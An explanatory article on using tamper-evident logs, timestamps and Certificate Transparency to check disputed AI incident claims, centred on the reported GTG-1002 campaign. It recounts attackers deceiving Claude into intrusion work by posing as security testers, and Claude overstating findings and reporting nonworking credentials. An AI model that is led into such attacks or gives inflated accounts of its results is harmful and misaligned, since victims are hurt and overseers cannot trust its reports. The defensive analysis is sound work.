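# Tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation as evidence about claimed AI incidents

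## What an incident claim says and what a record can prove

A tamper-evident log lets anyone who checks it detect a later change or deletion, but it does not prevent one. Remote attestation is a signed report from a piece of hardware about the software it has loaded, which someone elsewhere can check. Both come from ordinary computer security. They are relevant to AI because companies, governments and critics now publicly claim that someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever copies them run it), that a system acted on its own, or that no such thing happened. An incident claim here means any public statement that an AI incident did or did not happen. Most people who hear one cannot test it themselves, so they depend on what records exist, who kept them, and whether anyone could have altered them without being noticed.

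### The GTG-1002 report

A report from November 2025 shows the difficulty. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described intrusions that the company, which makes the Claude models, had detected that September. Anthropic attributed them to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, a coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a handful. Human operators picked the targets and approved the main steps, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in between.

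The report runs to thirteen pages, but outsiders found little in it that they could test. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explains that investigators of an intrusion usually publish indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the attackers' tools and the computers they worked from, that other defenders can look for in their own systems. Anthropic published none, so an organisation that suspected the same attackers had no way to check. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a security specialist known as djnn, who had expected domain names and file hashes and found little in the report verifiable. SC Media pointed out that Anthropic had not explained its attribution and that no government agency had publicly backed it, but added that this did not make the attribution wrong. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated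 cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) relayed the harsher view that the whole thing was "made up".

Indicators would have settled less than some of this criticism implies. They would have let victims confirm that an intrusion took place and that it came from the same machines as the others. They would have helped only partly in identifying who was behind it, and would not have shown what share of the work an AI did. To check the 80 to 90 percent figure, an outsider would need Anthropic's transcripts, which are its stored records of the inputs, reasoning, commands and results of each agent run.

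Anthropic has corrected and added to its account since publishing it. The day after publication, it changed the figure in its web summary from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Anthropic had passed indicators to organisations with which it has sharing agreements and did not want to release them to the public. In December 2025 Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), contains a fuller case for the attribution, based on the network the attackers used to hide their location, their choice of targets, and a work pattern that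 matched the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published the following June, gave more technical detail. It described how the AI exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected keys and tokens inside the victim's cloud systems and used them to move further in, while a human directed the final download of the stolen data. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) included indicators of compromise for several groups the company had caught since the 2025 campaign. It called that campaign "suspected state-sponsored", a weaker phrase than the "high confidence" of ten months earlier. According to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026), security experts largely applauded the new report, although it still gave no figures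 for the overall scale of misuse.

None of this is evidence from a second observer. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists the campaign under a "likely China nexus" actor, but it cites the same single source for every technique in the entry. The claim also changed as others repeated it. In written testimony, Graham placed the targets among foreign governments and global companies. At the same hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner spoke of an attack "against our country", and Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* described about 30 US targets. Representative Morgan Luttrell asked whether the attackers might now be "sleeping inside the program", and Graham replied that nobody had infiltrated Anthropic itself.

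### Claims that people run together

Luttrell's question conflated people misusing a model through ordinary accounts with people breaking into the company that built it, two events that leave quite different traces. The word "exfiltration" makes them easier to confuse. It means copying data out of the systems meant to hold it, and in debates about AI the data are usually model weights. In the GTG-1002 report the word refers to the victims' files, and no one has alleged that any weights were taken.

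The claims that cause most alarm are separate from misuse and from one another, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone, or the system itself, copied the weights out | A copy in outside hands that matches the developer's file, or transfer records of the right size from the machine that held it | Only records that cover every route out, including staff and removable drives |
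| A system acted without instruction | The complete transcript, with no input that asks for the act | One genuine input that asks for it |
| A copy is still running somewhere | The machine itself, or a trustworthy attestation of what it has loaded | No finite search; records can clear particular sites for particular dates |
| Nothing happened | Records complete enough that the event would have had to appear in them | One genuine record of the event |
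| Somebody staged it | Plans, scripts or testimony from the people who arranged it | Matching records from parties outside the alleged stager's control, which make staging harder to believe without excluding it |

An employee can steal a model's weights while the model behaves normally, and an agent can misbehave for hours without its weights moving. Somebody also has to load stolen weights onto suitable chips before there is a running copy.

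As the table shows, one good record can establish that something happened, but establishing that something did not happen takes records with high coverage, meaning that they captured a large share of the relevant activity. This puts whoever has to prove the negative at a disadvantage. That is the developer when the charge is theft, and the accuser when the charge is that a system acted without any instruction. A failed match can also mislead, because compressing stolen weights or saving them in another format produces a file that no longer matches the original exactly.

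Staging is a difficult case because a staged incident produces genuine logs. The commands ran and the machines recorded them accurately, but the explanation given for why they ran is false.

### Four questions, and where cryptography helps

A reader can ask whether any record comes from its stated source, whether it has been altered, whether it is complete, and what it means. Cryptography is very useful for verifying the source and detecting alteration, and somewhat useful for checking completeness, but it does not help with interpreting the record.

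Suppose a developer's log contains the line "02:14, run 88, no outbound transfer". A hash function turns the line into a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the line changes. The common hash function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. For example, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop added at the end it begins ef537f25. Nobody has publicly shown two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who kept the log line's hash from that night can tell whether the line they receive a year later is the same.

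A hash alone doesn't show who made it, though, so a forger could replace both the log line and its hash. To address this, the developer can add a digital signature, computed from the line and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature was made with that secret key. The check identifies only the key, so a thief who has copied it can also produce valid signatures. The developer can also write a new line a year later and sign that.

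What ties the developer's own hands is a commitment, which is a hash published at the time while the record itself stays private. Our log line is short enough to guess, so an outsider could hash a few likely versions and see which one fits. To stop this the developer first joins a long random string *r* to the record *m* and publishes

c = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". Later the developer reveals *r* and *m*, and everyone can recompute *c*. If it matches, the record existed in exactly this form no later than the day *c* appeared.

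In November 2025, Anthropic could have published a cryptographic commitment to its list of indicators without disclosing anything to the attackers. Each partner that received the list could then have checked that it had the same version as the others, and the public could have checked any later release the same way, though neither check would have shown whether the list was correct.

Completeness is harder to prove. If the developer numbers the entries and links their hashes together, a missing entry leaves a visible gap, but no such scheme can recover an event that nobody logged. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. Even a flawless log of every Claude request would not have shown what the operators did by hand on their own servers or with another company's model.

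Cryptographic checks cannot establish whether a log entry is true or what it means. If the monitoring software was watching the wrong network connection at 02:14, the entry "no outbound transfer" was false when it was written and will still pass every integrity check. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that did not work, so an authentic transcript would show a successful theft that never occurred. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, so someone reading the transcripts without context might mistake the intrusion for an authorised exercise.

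A log can also name the wrong party. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described criminals who used AI access keys stolen from its customers to run their attacks, so the activity appeared under the customers' names. Every entry in such a log is real and unaltered, but it names the victim instead of the attacker.

Even complete, signed and unaltered logs would not settle what the 80 to 90 percent figure means, because the AI's share depends on what is counted. Anthropic inferred the figure from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. The report applies it to tactical work, while Graham's written testimony applies it to the campaign's tasks. In one example in the report, Claude works for one to four hours and a human spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving, which puts the human's share of the time between about 1 and 14 percent. However,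 Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part of the system was building the framework that steered Claude, and that people did this. Including those hours would lower the AI's share. If only the decisions to move from scouting to attack are counted, the AI's share is zero, because humans made them.

### How far a record should move a reader

Records seldom prove a claim outright, so it helps to have a measure of how much they support it. The standard one is the likelihood ratio:

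P(record | claim true) / P(record | claim false)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding this record if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds you gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds you should give it now. A ratio of 20 is strong evidence for the claim, but a record with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's mind, however impressive it looks.

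Klein said the operators mostly kept to a nine-to-six day, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. This pattern is likely if they worked in an office in China and unlikely if they worked in Europe, so the ratio favouring China over Europe is well above 1. But a private Chinese company would keep the same hours as a state-sponsored group, so the ratio between those two is close to 1. The evidence for "state-sponsored" has to come from elsewhere, chiefly the choice of targets and the overlaps with earlier state operations that Klein also cited. Anthropic has since weakened another part of the case for state sponsorship. In its 2025 report it stressed how well-resourced and professional the group was, but in its 2026 report it warned that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because anyone can now achieve it with AI.

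Likelihood ratios from separate clues can be multiplied only if the clues are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Office hours, lunch breaks and holidays are close to being one clue, since an impostor who faked the first would probably fake the rest, so counting them as three would overstate the evidence.

The same measure applies to a record that shows no sign of an incident. A clean transfer log is evidence against a theft only to the extent that the log would have recorded one. If the thief had an unmonitored route, a clean log is about as likely with the theft as without it.

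A developer may have reason to hide an incident, and a government or a rival may have reason to inflate one, so no single party's word is enough. A developer may also have reason to publicise an incident. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of publicising GTG-1002's attack to frighten legislators into regulating open-source models out of existence. If LeCun was right about the motive, Anthropic's announcement is weaker evidence than an admission against interest would be, though it could still be entirely accurate. Logs from one of the companies that GTG-1002 broke into, matched against the indicators Anthropic shared privately, would be stronger evidence than either side's statements, because the company recorded them on its own machines and had no part in the dispute.

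## How a log reveals later changes

A developer that keeps its own log can rewrite an old entry, sign the new version and pass every signature check. Since 1991 cryptographers have found several ways to expose such a rewrite. All of them require someone the developer doesn't control to hold a small piece of data from before the change.

### Chaining, erasing keys and publishing

Take a log of eight entries, *e*₁ to *e*₈, in which *e*₃ is the line "02:14, run 88, no outbound transfer". To turn it into a hash chain, the operator computes for each entry a hash that also covers the previous hash:

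*c*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ ‖ *c*ᵢ₋₁)

The starting value *c*₀ is fixed. Changing entry *e*₃ changes hash *c*₃, which is used to compute *c*₄, and so on up to *c*₈. If an intruder edits *e*₃ but leaves the stored hashes alone, the entries and hashes will detectably mismatch. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two entries also creates a detectable mismatch.

The operator can hide a change more easily, because it holds every entry and computing a hash requires no secret. It can change *e*₃, recalculate *c*₃ to *c*₈ and hand over a consistent chain. Even with a million entries, this takes an ordinary computer seconds. Only someone who kept the old *c*₈ can detect the change.

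In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a bare chain as one stage of a logging system for AI agents. They edited a 10,000-event log at ten positions, and the chain exposed the change at nine. Those nine detections depended on the attacker not recalculating the later hashes. The chain missed the change to the last event because no later entry contained that event's hash. It also exposed none of their ten forks, in which an operator writes a second complete history from some point onward.

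One remedy is to make each entry depend on a secret and then destroy the secret. The goal is that someone who takes over a machine today can't alter yesterday's entries unnoticed, which Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named forward integrity in 1997. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* set out a full protocol a year later. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start by sharing a secret key, *A*₀. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key and the latest hash in the chain to compute a message authentication code, a tag that only someone with the key can produce. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one.

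Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives after the fifth entry finds the sixth key but cannot work out the third from it. The intruder can delete *e*₃ but cannot write a replacement with a valid tag. The trusted machine can recompute every key from *A*₀, and it will detect the damage the next time the two machines communicate.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that an intruder who has taken over the machine can write anything to the log from then on. They also noted that cryptography cannot prevent deletion, which requires a write-once disk or a paper printout. They recall that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. The scheme is harder to rely on for incident claims because it assumes an intruder who arrives after logging begins, and the operator is present from the start. An operator that secretly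 kept *A*₀ can regenerate every key and rewrite the whole log. Forward-secure keys can therefore help a developer check that a thief did not tamper with its records, but they give a critic of the developer little reassurance.

Publication constrains the operator. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a service to which clients send only the hash of a document. The service returns a signed certificate containing the time and data from the previous certificate, and later tells the client who made the next request. A challenger can ask that next client for their certificate, which should contain the first client's hash, and can repeat the check with later clients. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert it into certificates that other clients already hold. The only remaining fraud is to create a fake chain "long enough to exhaust the most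 suspicious challenger that one anticipates".

Their alternative scheme needs no central service. It uses the document's hash to choose *k* other clients effectively at random, and each must sign and date the hash. If a fraction ε of clients are dishonest, a forger needs about (1/ε)ᵏ attempts to get a selection made up entirely of dishonest clients. If half are dishonest and *k* = 40, that is about a trillion attempts.

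A year later, *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) suggested combining everyone's hashes into a single hash each day and printing it in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries keep newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter copies in many buildings.

### An eight-entry tree

With a chain, someone who has only the published *c*₈ must work through every entry after *e*₃ to confirm that *e*₃ belongs to the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving one event was in a chain of 80 million might require 800 megabytes of data. Their design, the history tree, required 3 kilobytes.

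The history tree is a Merkle tree that can grow. The operator first hashes each entry, so that *h*₁ = H(*e*₁) and so on, and then hashes the results in pairs until one is left:

*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), and likewise *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈

*h*₁₂₃₄ = H(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄), and likewise *h*₅₆₇₈

*T*₈ = H(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈)

The operator publishes only the top hash, *T*₈, which is 32 bytes long. Suppose a journalist saved it and later receives *e*₃ from the developer. To prove that *e*₃ was in the log, the developer also sends *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈, and the journalist does the following:

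1. Hash *e*₃ to get *h*₃.
2. Combine *h*₃ with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄.
3. Combine *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ to get *h*₁₂₃₄.
4. Combine *h*₁₂₃₄ with *h*₅₆₇₈ and compare the result with the saved *T*₈.

If they match, *e*₃ was the third entry, word for word, when the developer published *T*₈. This is called an inclusion proof. The journalist has seen only hashes derived from the other seven entries, but short entries need the random string described earlier to prevent people from guessing them.

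A consistency proof shows that a longer log extends a shorter one. Say the journalist also saved the top hash from when the log had six entries:

*T*₆ = H(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆)

(Crosby and Wallach put blank markers where entries 7 and 8 will go, but the principle is the same.) The developer sends *h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. The journalist checks that H(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆) is *T*₆ and that H(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ H(*h*₅₆ ‖ *h*₇₈)) is *T*₈. If the developer had changed *e*₃ between the two dates, the new tree would have a different *h*₁₂₃₄. The old value would not produce *T*₈, and the new value would not produce *T*₆. To pass both checks, the developer would need two different inputs with the same hash.

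An inclusion proof, which shows that an entry belongs to a log, grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. For a log of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Most of the computing effort goes into signatures. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

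These proofs protect a log only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one honest auditor and require whoever submits an entry to pass the new top hash to auditors immediately. An operator that knows nobody will check a particular top hash can tamper with the entries it covers. The operator can also show different top hashes to different people, known as a split view, which is why some public logs rely on outside witnesses.

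### What the hashes leave open

Entries at the end of a log are vulnerable to tampering until the operator publishes a top hash that covers them. Numbering the entries does not reveal whether any are missing from the end, because a log that stops at entry 88 looks the same whether the run finished there or somebody removed the rest. Schneier and Kelsey proposed ending each log with a closing entry that an intruder cannot forge at an earlier point, so a log without one is suspect.

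Publishing more often also shrinks the exposed part of the log. Agent Flight Recorder sends a top hash to a public blockchain after every 100 events, which leaves up to 100 seconds unprotected if the agent produces one event a second. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this costs $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles on Ethereum. Publishing every ten events leaves only up to ten seconds unprotected and raises the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95. These costs depend on the fees they assumed, and an operator can still publish late unless somebody is watching for the missing hash.

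A broken log is weaker evidence of a cover-up than it may look. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado point out in *HARDLOG* that a crash can wipe a half-finished integrity check from memory, making an innocent failure look like tampering. Someone who finds a gap therefore needs to know how often that machine crashes.

Integrity checks cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) measured this gap in another agent logging system. The system captured every expected model call and every expected tool call made through the common MCP interface. But across ten test scenarios, it captured on average only 65 percent of the kinds of evidence each scenario required, because it did not yet record some categories of event. A developer could truthfully describe such a log as unaltered even if about a third of the relevant kinds of evidence were missing.

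These checks also cannot expose an entry that was false from the start, whether the cause was a faulty sensor, an intruder or a lying operator. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that anyone who holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false record and that nothing downstream will detect it. A Merkle tree does prevent the entry's author from revising the lie after other evidence emerges, which is useful when investigators can compare the entry with records from elsewhere.

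The time in an entry, such as "02:14", comes from the machine's own clock, which may be wrong or which somebody may have reset. NovaFabric therefore obtains a signed timestamp from an outside authority, in a standard format called RFC 3161. The timestamp shows that the record existed by a certain moment, but its author could have written it long before. To show that the record is not older than it seems, the author can include something that nobody could have predicted, such as that morning's top hash from a stranger's log. The record must then date from between that hash and the timestamp.

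Even this dates only the record. The event may have happened earlier, unless the system cannot act without making a record. Haber and Stornetta's example was a telephone switch that could not handle a call without data from the previous one.

### Logging systems for AI agents

HardLog, which Ahmad and colleagues built in 2022, applies that idea to ordinary computers. Before the operating system starts a program or changes a user's permissions, the log entry must reach a separate storage device that the computer can add to but not erase. Less risky events go ahead at once, and their entries follow within 15 milliseconds. An attacker needs a few hundred milliseconds to wipe a log, so nearly all of the log survives, whereas a tamper-evident log would only have shown that it had been wiped.

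The designs from 2026 deal specifically with AI agents. Agent Flight Recorder and NovaFabric run alongside the agent. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a protocol in which the services that the agent calls do the recording instead.

| Design | Who makes the record | Measured cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardLog | The computer's operating system, which passes entries to a separate device | 6.3 percent average slowdown | The computer was honest until the break-in, and nobody physically attacks the device |
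| Agent Flight Recorder | Software on the agent's host | Median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20.3 and 272 for plain logging | Every action passes through the recorder |
| NovaFabric | Software around the agent, sealed with the operator's key | A test with 314 machines lost no records but handled at most 61.6 requests a second | The recording software and the key holder are honest |
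| Sello | The service that receives the agent's call | Median of 0.45 milliseconds and 467 bytes per receipt, without network time | At least one service is honest, and services choose to take part |

Delay is not the main obstacle. Agent Flight Recorder's abstract gives the added delay as 48 microseconds, but that is the total, which is about 27 microseconds more than plain logging. Roughly one event in a hundred takes about 30 milliseconds because the software then prepares a top hash for publication, but model calls and tool calls usually take far longer. NovaFabric's bottleneck is more serious, since the slowest one percent of uploads took at least 26.8 seconds.

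The evidence that these systems catch tampering is limited. The complete Agent Flight Recorder detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork, with no false alarms, but Bindschaedler and colleagues generated the log and planted the changes themselves. They used their only data from real agents, 38 events from five coding runs, to measure speed. NovaFabric rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried. It also has a procedure for outsiders to check records with standard tools, but no independent party has used it yet.

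Their threat models matter more for incident claims. Agent Flight Recorder preserves what the host recorded before an intruder took over, but does not guarantee the integrity of entries written afterwards. NovaFabric can detect changes by anyone outside a trusted group, and that group includes whoever runs the recording software and holds the signing key. When a developer's conduct is in dispute, the developer is usually inside that group. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder in a trusted execution environment so that an outsider could check that the operator had not disabled it, but they have not built this.

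### Receipts from the other side

Sello avoids the problem by excluding the operator from making the record. When an agent calls a participating service, it presents an authorisation token containing its owner's public encryption key. The service signs a receipt that contains hashes of the request and the response, encrypts it so that only the owner can read it, and submits it to a public Merkle log. The owner later searches the log for that token and decrypts the matching receipts. Even an operator that completely controls the agent cannot forge a receipt, because it does not have the service's signing key.

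Receipts are more independent than an operator's log, but they cover less. The operator can record the agent's prompts, its local commands and the approvals it received, while a service can record only the calls that reach it. An agent that does all its damage on its own machine, or sends stolen files to a server outside the scheme, generates no receipts. Figuera concedes that the owner cannot distinguish such an agent from one that did nothing. A service could also collude with the operator to invent a call.

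A web server that GTG-1002 entered through a software flaw would have issued no receipt, because the group presented no token. But if the group had then used a victim's stolen token at a participating service, the receipt would have gone to the victim, because the token contained the victim's key. The victim could then have discovered the theft from its own receipts, without relying on Anthropic.

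The operator's log and the services' receipts are most useful together. If a service holds a receipt for a call that is missing from the log, either the log is incomplete or the service is lying, and a second service's receipt for the same activity would help decide which. A log entry without a matching receipt is much weaker evidence, since the service may never have joined the scheme. If both records exist and their hashes match, the account can be false only if the operator and the service colluded.

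A log operator can return only ten of twenty receipts, and each of the ten will pass every check. The agent's owner can avoid this by downloading the entire log or by asking services to submit receipts to several logs. The owner also decides whether anybody else sees the contents, so a developer that owns the agent could withhold awkward receipts. These problems are hypothetical for now. Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero, and services have little reason to adopt it unless customers or regulators demand it.

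### When the signatures age

A dispute about an incident can last for years, and a signature algorithm may fail in the meantime. Somebody may find a flaw in it, or computers may become powerful enough to break keys of the length it uses. Sello signs its receipts with the Ed25519 algorithm, and NovaFabric uses both Ed25519 and ECDSA. A large enough quantum computer could forge both kinds of signature. The newer US post-quantum standards are meant to withstand such computers.

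If a signature algorithm breaks, anybody who can exploit the flaw can sign a record today and date it last year. Genuine old signatures then look no different from forged ones. Bayer and colleagues described the solution in 1992. While the algorithm is still sound, the holder of a document *D* with signature σ gets a timestamp on the pair (*D*, σ). The signature remains credible after a later break, because the timestamp shows that the pair existed when only the owner of the key could have made it. The holder can protect the timestamp in the same way, by getting a new one from a stronger system before the old system fails.

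The new timestamp has to cover both the document and the old certificate. Haber and Stornetta originally proposed renewing only the certificate, but that fails if the hash function is broken, because a forger could then produce a second document with the same hash and the certificate would match both.

RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, specifies a routine for archives to do this. If only the signature on a timestamp is weakening, the archive timestamps the old timestamp. If the hash function is weakening, the archive must rehash the documents, together with their old timestamps, using a stronger function. A Merkle tree lets one new timestamp cover many documents.

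Renewal works only if it happens before anyone can forge the signatures. Whoever first finds a flaw may keep it secret, so an archive cannot safely wait for a public announcement. Signatures from outsiders, such as timestamp authorities and services that issue receipts, are the most worth protecting, because a developer holds its own key and could always forge its own signatures. A top hash that strangers copied down or a newspaper printed is safer still, because its value as evidence depends on the hash function and not on any signature.

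New records can use post-quantum signatures from the start. NovaFabric's format allows ML-DSA, one of the US standards, alongside older algorithms. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that a verifier that accepts either kind is only as safe as the weaker one, so verifiers must decide for themselves which algorithms to trust and reject records that carry only a retired one. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces 2,420-byte signatures, compared with 64 bytes for the signature in a Sello receipt, so using it would make each receipt about six times as large.

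Another weakness of Sello is that it publishes encrypted receipts in a permanent public log, and its current encryption is not post-quantum. If that encryption fails, anyone who kept a copy of the log will be able to read the receipts, and adding new timestamps cannot prevent this.

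## Certificate Transparency and outside witnesses

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs behind most secure websites, has relied for more than a decade on outsiders to save and compare top hashes. The system is the best available test of how well outsiders do this.

### The DigiNotar compromise

A secure website sends each visitor's browser a certificate, which states that a particular public key belongs to that web address and is signed by a company called a certificate authority. Browsers trust a long list of authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any site, so an attacker who hacks one authority can impersonate a site that has never dealt with it.

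In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued rogue certificates. *Black Tulip* (2012), the report by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, dates the break-in to 17 June and the first rogue certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed one for google.com. Attackers used that certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran, before somebody posted it publicly on 28 August.

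Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but could not tell whether there were more. DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted or altered records there. Investigators also found serial numbers that matched nothing in the company's official records. They could still use suspicious log entries as clues, but could not treat a lack of them as evidence that nothing had happened.

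### One certificate's path through the logs

Certificate Transparency puts a copy of the record where the authority cannot reach it. Kong, James and colleagues, in *CTng*, a 2026 paper that proposes a successor, describe the present process. Suppose the owner of example.org wants a 90-day certificate:

1. The authority checks that the applicant controls example.org. It then prepares a precertificate, which has the content of the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
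2. The authority sends the precertificate to at least two public logs. Each log's operator returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the site's owner.
4. Each operator merges the entry into its Merkle tree and signs the new top hash.
5. A visitor's browser checks the timestamps and rejects the certificate if there are too few.
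6. Organisations called monitors download the logs, check that each has only grown, and can alert the owner of example.org to any certificate in its name.

Chrome requires timestamps from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for longer ones. At least two different operators must run these logs. Firefox began enforcing a similar rule on desktop computers in February 2025, as Keeler (2025) announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*.

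The browser accepts the operator's promise without checking the log. An operator can therefore sign a timestamp and leave the certificate out of the log, which satisfies browsers but hides the certificate from monitors. Requiring two operators makes this harder, but the certificate authority chooses which approved logs to use, so a corrupt authority could pick two corrupt operators.

### What the logs exposed

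In September 2015, Google found that the logs contained a precertificate for google.com that nobody at Google had requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, attributed it to internal testing at Symantec, which owned the certificate authority that issued it. The precertificate was valid for one day, and they had no reason to think it had put users at risk.

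Symantec then investigated itself and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, reported that Google found several more with a few minutes' work in the logs. Symantec audited again and announced another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Whether or not anyone at Symantec meant to mislead, its first count was far too low, and outsiders could show this without access to its systems. No outsider could do the same today for a developer's account of an AI incident.

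The logs are less useful when nobody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up web addresses. The certificates were in public logs, but nobody raised the alarm until more than 18 months after the first one was issued. Zhang (2025) gave the details in *Incident Report*, posted to a public mailing list.

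Cloudflare operates logs and a monitor that alerts its customers to unauthorised certificates. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the company admits that the monitor did not send alerts for IP addresses. It also admits that it had not enabled alerts for some of its own domains, because poor filtering produced more alerts than it could keep up with. Staff also misrouted two private reports before a public one reached the right team.

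Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". Unlike browsers, most programs that use its lookup service accept unlogged certificates, so they would have accepted Fina's certificates even if Fina had never logged them. The logs also could not show whether anyone had misused the certificates. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse, but it could not verify Fina's claim that it had destroyed the private keys.

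### When the log itself fails

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor called Cert Spotter, counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. He attributes only one to a security compromise, probably that of the log that DigiCert (2020) shut down after finding that an intruder might have obtained its signing key. Faulty storage and software caused most of the others. In six cases, the operator issued timestamps for certificates that never entered the log. Ayer recommends that operators store a signed top hash covering a certificate before they return its timestamp. Let's Encrypt (2025) describes a newer type of log that eliminates the permitted delay between issuing a timestamp and adding the certificate to the log.

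One failure looked exactly like tampering. On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter computed the top hash of a log called Yeti 2022 from its 65,569,149 entries and got a different value from the one the operator had signed. Ayer reports in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) that the mismatch came from one entry. Ayer flipped the bits of that entry's correct hash one at a time and found that a single flip reproduced the signed top hash. The likely cause was a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The operator could not repair the log because it had already signed the wrong value.

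Browser makers could retire Yeti 2022 without breaking any websites, because every certificate in it also carried timestamps from other logs. An AI developer that kept only one incident log would have no other log to fall back on. Ayer could diagnose the fault only because the log's contents were public. Someone with only the top hashes of a private log would have seen a mismatch but could not have told whether it was an accident or a cover-up.

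### Split views and the trouble with gossip

A monitor can check only the version of the log that the operator shows it. Take the eight-entry log from earlier, in which *e*₃ is "02:14, run 88, no outbound transfer". Suppose a transfer did take place, and the developer builds two trees that differ only in that entry. It shows the truthful tree to a regulator that already has the network records, and the false one to a journalist. Both get valid inclusion proofs and new top hashes that correctly extend the versions they saw before. They will discover the split view only if they compare top hashes. Two different signed top hashes for the same number of entries prove that something is wrong with the log, and anyone can check this proof.

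Ayer's list includes four logs with inconsistent top hashes, all apparently caused by accidents. One operator reused a log's key for a test log, another botched a database recovery, and a third connected a test log to live storage, which ruined two logs. The list would not include a deliberate split view that went undetected.

The early remedy was gossip, in which users' software exchanges top hashes automatically. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) describes a scheme in which browsers exchange these hashes with the web servers they visit, and one exchange with somebody outside the attack is enough to expose the attack. Top hashes are not private, since everyone should have the same ones. But if a log cannot prove that it contains a certificate, the browser has to report that certificate's timestamp, which reveals a site the user visited.

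*Think Global, Act Local* (2020) adds that web servers could use gossip to track visitors, and that clients gossiping directly, without a web server between them, have no clear way to find each other. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) calls the problem "remarkably hard in practice" and proposes that routers collect the top hashes instead, which would require changes to the networks. Kong and colleagues report that nobody has standardised or deployed gossip for Certificate Transparency. *Fortress* (2026) returns to gossip, using relationships that users already have, such as those in messaging apps' contact lists.

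Chrome instead checks a small sample of the timestamps its users receive. If it checks each with probability *p*, and attackers send users *n* rogue certificates, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ
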